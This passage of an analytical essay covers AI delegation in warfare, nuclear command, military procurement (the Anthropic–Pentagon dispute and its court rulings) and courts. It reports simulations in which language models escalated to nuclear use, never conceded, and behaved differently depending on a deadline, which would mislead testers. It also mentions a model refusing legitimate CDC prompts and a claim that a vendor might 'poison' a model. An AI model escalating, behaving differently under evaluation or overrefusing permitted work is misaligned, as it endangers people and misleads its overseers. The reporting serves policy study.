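The ICRC thought important elements were still missing, but in a working paper before the session it had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations at the convention's review conference, which takes place every five years.

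The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November, but talks ran through the night and it ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. It renewed the expert group's mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to continue developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and to consider other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

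The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations. The rule also influenced the wording of the new mandate. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate". Some news reports nevertheless announced that formal negotiations had begun, a description the objecting states had rejected. The two-year timetable falls between the one year that campaigners wanted and the five that the United States had proposed. The parties postponed the question of whether the rules should be binding.

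The mandate also leaves the moral question open. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that the discussions would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. That framing suits arguments about distinction, proportionality and predictability better than arguments about dignity. People who argue from dignity usually appeal to the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes an ICRC meeting that examined whether those principles could ever allow a machine to have the power of life and death. States that reject a new treaty are unlikely to agree that the clause already imposes the same limits. The final text could therefore restrict autonomous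 weapons quite strictly and still contain no absolute limit on targeting people.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate such an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right, since the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. But the states that refused to promise a binding result in 2026 will also have a veto in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives them a reason to change their position.

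Supporters of a treaty could try to bypass the states that oppose it. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, a conference open to all states must follow. A majority is at least 65 parties, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of the 76 states that supported negotiations in September, 70 were parties to the convention, so supporters may already have the votes. But a government that signs a joint statement may not be willing to defy the United States and Russia in a formal vote. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as" the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus, so a single state might still be able to block the protocol at the end. The General Assembly could instead launch negotiations by majority vote, but the resulting treaty would bind only the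 states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

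## Launching nuclear weapons

Nuclear launch is the other military example on the Global Call's list. Governments have promised more about it than about the autonomous weapons they discuss in Geneva. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a machine could do a lot to bring about a launch without making the final decision, and the promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

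### From a warning to a launch

A country that comes under nuclear attack goes through four steps before it fires back.

- *Detection.* Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars track the missiles some minutes later. AI could pick out launches faster or from poorer data.
- *Assessment.* Officers judge whether the signals show a real attack, how big it is and where it is heading. AI could combine the signals with intelligence reports and estimate the chance that the attack is real.
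- *Decision.* The head of state decides whether and how to respond, usually from options that planners prepared in advance. AI could draft the options or rank them.
- *Transmission.* Officers check that the order is genuine and pass it to the crews who launch the missiles. AI could protect the network from intruders or route orders around damaged links.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. A president might therefore have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Suppose software reports a 97% chance that the attack is real and recommends one of three options. The president still formally makes the decision, but she cannot inspect the sensor data herself, and with eight minutes left she is unlikely to overrule the software. If its assessment is wrong, her review is unlikely to catch the mistake.

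AI does not yet seem central to nuclear operations, at least in the United States. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that bringing AI into these operations was "taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, although work continued on the cybersecurity of command networks. But a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

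### A false alarm and a "dead hand"

Two Soviet cases from the 1980s, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009), show why the steps around the decision matter.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

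Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. A rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have allowed a program to do his job. A program would not necessarily have done worse, since programmers could easily have included the rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike. But they had not foreseen the sunlight, and Petrov could doubt the whole system in a way its designers had not planned for. He later said he had been only about 50% sure, so the case hardly proves that people are reliable.

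Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, was designed for the possibility that an American strike would kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. The leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, light and radiation sensors to look for nuclear explosions, and checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles while flying over the country. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

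So people switched Perimeter on, and a crew would have fired the rockets. But the crew would have known little beyond what the system showed them. The government could truthfully have said that a human made the decision, even if the crew had no real way to decide otherwise.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2022, in a paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024. It was China's first such statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). A month later, Congress addressed the subject in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. The section is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on particular systems.

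Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After they met in Washington in September, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency was vaguer, saying that Xi had called on the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep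 humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The table compares these commitments with a United Nations resolution from December 2025.

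| Commitment | What people must control | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Decision and transmission, plus any detection and assessment that counts as "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US defence law, 2024 | Human action to carry out the president's decision; AI must also not weaken other safeguards, such as checks on whether orders are genuine | Mainly transmission, on the assumption that the president decides |
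| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | All four, but without a definition of control |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent | "Any military decisions", with no autonomy for "major military actions" | Decision |

The 2022 commitment is stronger than the Biden-Xi understanding because it covers actions that inform the decision, so it would probably require a person in Petrov's role, whereas the understanding would not. But none of these texts defines how much time or information the person must have, and outsiders would find it very hard to check what the software does. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposed barring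 AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Such a cyberattack could convince a government that a nuclear strike was coming, even if people controlled every missile.

### Why three states voted against their own principle

Mexico led the work on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the resolution, which is not legally binding, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

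The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

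France explained the three Western votes in its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025). The three governments said that the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but they also repeated their commitment to human control. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had done so among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage theirs.

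The Western objection has some basis. The preamble mentions AI's possible benefits for disarmament, but not that AI could catch false alarms. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Still, the resolution demands human control over command systems that use AI rather than prohibiting AI in them, and the three states say they already practise such control. RSIS suggests that nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. This seems a better explanation, since a government can reinterpret its own promise more easily than a demand from 118 other states.

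### Language models in simulated crises

Some recent experiments suggest how current AI might behave if it had more power over these decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

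On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and did not tell the opponent.

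In 95% of the games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threatening postures but not the use of a weapon. Actual use was less common, though still frequent:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

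Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline and in 17% of those without. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every such game it played against another model.

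These results are weak evidence of how often a real system would launch. There were only 21 games, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Some models were told to play a risk-tolerant leader, and every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged them to press on. A model may also behave differently when it is playing a game.

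Some other evidence supports these findings. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In 2025 he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Gemini was ruthless there too, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this put them at a disadvantage. So the differences between models probably do not come only from the way Payne wrote his crises. These results are a good reason not to give these models launch authority, but improved models might behave better.

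### An error that nobody can correct

The argument from irreversibility is meant to apply even if models improve. If a program wrongly refuses someone a benefit, officials can pay it later and engineers can fix the program. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the war that follows may leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Even a tiny error rate therefore seems unacceptable.

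Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a warning network produces ten serious false alarms a year, and a program with launch authority mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a real attack. The chance of an accidental launch is then about

10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000 per year.

If a system has a 0.1% chance of launching by accident each year, the chance of at least one accidental launch over 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>50</sup>, or about 4.9%. If an accidental launch would start a war that killed 100 million people, the expected loss is 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 deaths a year. That makes the error rate far too high for this use, although it would be excellent in a parole program.

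But people make mistakes too. If officers would wrongly launch in one false alarm in 1,000, the expected loss from leaving the decision to them is a million deaths a year, ten times the expected loss with the machine. If the loss is treated as infinite, because a nuclear war might end humanity and all future generations, then any chance of error gives an infinite expected loss for both people and machines, and we can no longer use expected losses to compare them. Irreversibility alone therefore justifies an extremely strict condition on delegation, but not an absolute limit.

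The argument is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of testing such a system. To be 95% confident that a program errs less than once in 10,000 alarms, testers would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without an error. RSIS notes that little data exists for training or testing AI in nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. Simulated alarms include only the problems that somebody thought of, and nobody had thought of the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. The human record does not prove safety either, but it includes real alarms. A conditional limit could therefore last indefinitely, because nobody knows how to show that a machine has met the condition.

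A president cannot undo a nuclear launch, but one who waits can still launch later if her forces survive. This is another reason to slow the process down, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

### Could an automatic response prevent a war?

Supporters of automation reply that waiting may invite an attack. An enemy might hope to kill the leaders and cut their communications before they can respond, but would gain nothing by this if retaliation were automatic. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a similar argument in 2019, when they proposed an AI-based response system for the United States. Payne also cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A leader who knows that retaliation is assured may also feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

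The expected-loss calculation can support this objection. Suppose automation adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of accidental war but cuts the chance of a deliberate first strike from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The total risk falls from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If both kinds of war are equally bad, automation saves lives on average. But nobody can measure these probabilities, and the conclusion reverses if automation adds more risk than it removes.

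There is little reason to expect an automatic launch system to greatly reduce the risk of attack for a country whose submarines could retaliate after it lost its capital. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, says that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but that Russia does. The discussion also considers whether AI could eventually make submarines easier to find, which would weaken this argument. An automatic system also deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret during the Cold War.

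Perimeter also shows that a government can prepare for the death of its leaders without letting a machine decide. It can authorise surviving officers to retaliate, and give them better information and more time than Perimeter's crew would have had. An enemy would still have to expect retaliation, though with slightly less certainty because the officers might refuse. The deterrence objection is therefore a good argument against always requiring the president's personal order, but a weak one against requiring a human decision.

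## A supplier's refusal to the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an army can try to limit how the army uses it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. One federal court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

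### From a contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always contained the two prohibitions.

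In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

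Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

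Both sides had been arguing publicly since January, and each issued a statement on 26 February. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, said that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. If Parnell was telling the truth, Anthropic was refusing to allow two uses that the department did not plan, and the dispute was about who would decide whether to allow them if the department changed its mind.

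The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He said he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "we are very close here".

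Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Lin's order gives few details of the terms. It mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, and a leaked memo in which Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor, dismissed this as "safety theater". Under Hegseth's January instruction, any such safeguard would have to coexist with an "any lawful use" clause. Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in February that more than 100 Google workers had asked for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini.

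### Different reasons for the two limits

Amodei (2026) gives the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making its systems more reliable.

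This reason depends on how well the model performs, so it supports only a conditional limit. It does not rely on the argument that a machine should never decide to kill a person. But Amodei's statement does not include a test that a model would have to pass before the limit was lifted. The usage policy left Anthropic to judge when Claude was good enough, which the department could fairly question.

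He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considered it "incompatible with democratic values". Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone.

Suppose a human analyst needs about a day to assemble one profile. A thousand analysts working 250 days a year would produce 250,000 profiles annually and take about 1,360 years to cover 340 million Americans. The labour required has therefore protected most people's privacy, even where the law did not. A program that assembled profiles in seconds would remove that protection, and a more accurate program would reveal more.

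This reason does not depend on how well the model performs. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove that secondary worry about reliability, but they would strengthen the main objection. The main objection also has little to do with delegation, because it would still apply if a human official read every profile and made every decision that followed. In effect, Anthropic wanted a conditional limit on what a machine may decide and an absolute limit on what the state may do with a machine.

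### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Anthropic could not enforce either limit itself. According to Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and users agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores or directly observe how the department uses the model. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models, but Lin found that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual.

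If an officer had used Claude to build profiles of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. The company could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version. A limit built into the model, by contrast, makes it refuse the request, so the limit doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. But it can block legitimate work. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and other companies to fix this.

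An army can reasonably worry about such refusals. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. But Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. The department tests each new version before using it, and Lin noted that many other defence suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

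Michael had a better example of Anthropic's influence over operations. He said that at a meeting in December, the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. An officer whose base is under attack by a drone swarm can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even this one would have involved a private company in military decisions when the department wanted an exception.

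### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two statutes, which Anthropic's appeal brief describes as separate legal authorities (Anthropic, 2026). Lin's court in San Francisco considered the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

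Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

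The government argued that it would have made the designation over Anthropic's refusal to accept its clause even if the company had said nothing in public. Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also thought that officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have kept negotiating a contract with it.

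The government's strongest fact is that when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with designation on 24 February, he demanded that it accept the clause, not that it stop talking. The evidence about motive is therefore somewhat mixed for the designation, but much less so for the wider measures. A dispute over military contracts does not explain why agencies with no role in national security had to drop Claude, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on business with contractors.

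Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. That section concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. But she did not order the department to use Claude or to accept any limit. She wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendor.

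### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

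Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she thought the company did, but this appears to be a mistake, because that was the majority's view.

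The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings.

| | Section 3252 (Lin) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, on Lin's reading | No, on the majority's reading |
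| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The majority read "otherwise manipulate" broadly, to include simply operating or controlling a product. Whether the company counts as a risk therefore depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which relies on the passages of the opinion quoted in Anthropic's petition. On this reading, a company that restricts how an army can use its software may count as a risk even if it acts openly and from good motives.

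This makes some sense from a commander's point of view, because if software fails to do what she needs in battle, it hardly matters whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer is responsible. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But these remarks apply to every large language model. The majority's reading also seems very broad, since software licences commonly restrict what customers may do. In both statutes the word "otherwise" follows sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind.

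The wording cannot fully explain the courts' disagreement, because both also considered whether the government had retaliated and reached different conclusions. The D.C. Circuit's April order called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On that account, the department was reacting to a contract term, whereas Lin thought it was reacting mainly to criticism.

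Both rulings can stand at once. Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, while the section 4713 designation still keeps Anthropic out of the department's covered procurements. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings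 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases is a small sample. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight Lin's ruling.

### Who may draw the limit?

The department's best argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, an army's powers would depend on which software it had bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, is aligned with Trump, but the concern is not only partisan. A Lawfare analysis that found serious legal problems with the designation also granted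 that Claude raised some concerns about its vendor's reliability.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. The company trains and tests Claude, so it may know more than its customers about how the model fails. If it sold Claude for a use it believed would kill people by mistake, it would share responsibility for those deaths. An engineering firm may likewise refuse to supply a crane for a load it thinks the crane cannot carry, even if lifting the load is legal.

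Anthropic has no comparable expertise in what a democracy should allow its government to know about people. On that question it has only the freedom of any citizen or company to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. That freedom justifies refusing a contract, but it doesn't entitle the company to decide the question for everyone else. The department remained free to buy from a competitor.

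Hegseth's word "veto" was therefore an exaggeration if, as he said, he had many other vendors. It would be more accurate if one company made the only adequate model, or if all the leading companies refused together. A supplier's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the government has alternatives, but then refusing does little to prevent the use the supplier objects to. Without alternatives, a refusal could stop a lawful policy that voters had chosen, which makes the democratic objection much more serious.

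The demand for "all lawful uses" also assumes that the law is an adequate limit. Amodei argued that any mass surveillance with AI that is now legal is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. The executive branch usually makes the first judgement about what is lawful, and courts may take years to review it, if they ever hear of a secret program. Congress therefore has good reason to act. If it banned the purchase of Americans' records without a warrant, the ban would bind the department whichever company supplied the software, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover that kind of surveillance.

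## Judging people in court

Italy has passed a law covering one of Weizenbaum's examples, the judge. Its first general statute on AI, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, reserves judicial decisions for human beings, however good the software becomes. American courts let judges consult a computer's estimate of how dangerous a defendant is. In some commercial disputes, the parties can now agree to have an AI write the first draft of the decision.

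### Italy's Article 15

Article 15 applies to any use of AI in judicial work. Its official text, reproduced in BioDiritto (2025), reserves for the magistrate every decision about how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what measure to adopt. The Italian word *magistrato* covers prosecutors as well as judges. The limit is absolute, since the article exempts no system, however accurate.

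The Italian rule also covers more of the process than a promise about the final decision alone, such as the Biden-Xi understanding on nuclear weapons. A court could not let a program decide which witness told the truth and then have the judge pass sentence on that basis.

AI may still be used to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle related administration, under rules set by the Ministry of Justice. Until the European Union's AI Act takes full effect, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts.

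"Simplifying judicial work" is vague. Suppose a judge with 40 cases to finish asks a program for 40 draft judgments, reads each for five minutes and signs them all. She has formally made every decision but barely reviewed the drafts. Article 15 does not say how much of the work she must do herself, and it contains no penalty. Under the strict reading in a guidance document published by Giustizia Insieme, AI is welcome for routine tasks in court offices but can never replace a magistrate's reasoning or assessment of the evidence. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, is less sure that the law can control AI's effects on criminal trials, and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law.

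China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in a December 2022 opinion. It told lower courts that AI may not replace judges however far the technology develops, that AI results are for reference only, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. But the opinion also supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. If a judge has to justify every deviation to her superiors, she has a strong reason to avoid rulings that the software would flag.

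### Risk scores in American courts

A risk score combines facts such as a defendant's age and past convictions into an estimate of how likely he is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Many American judges see such scores when they set bail, and some see them at sentencing.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the formula, which was a trade secret, and that the scores described people like him rather than him as an individual. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to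 determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings about the scores' limitations and told judges to give other reasons for the sentence.

This rule about decision support is hard to enforce. A judge can read that a man is "high risk", decide on a six-year sentence and then list reasons that do not mention the score. She may not know how much the score influenced her.

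The scores also raised a problem about fairness that no judge can avoid. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed how both could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who do, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

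*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose *v* is 60% and *m* is 30% for two groups. If half of the first group reoffend, the score wrongly flags about 47% of the members who would not reoffend. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags only about 12%. Unless predictions are perfect, nobody can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, and the same limit applies to a human judge's predictions. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, which is a value judgement, like choosing the cut-off in parole.

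### From the bail simulation to real courts

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that a machine could improve on judges. They trained a program on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

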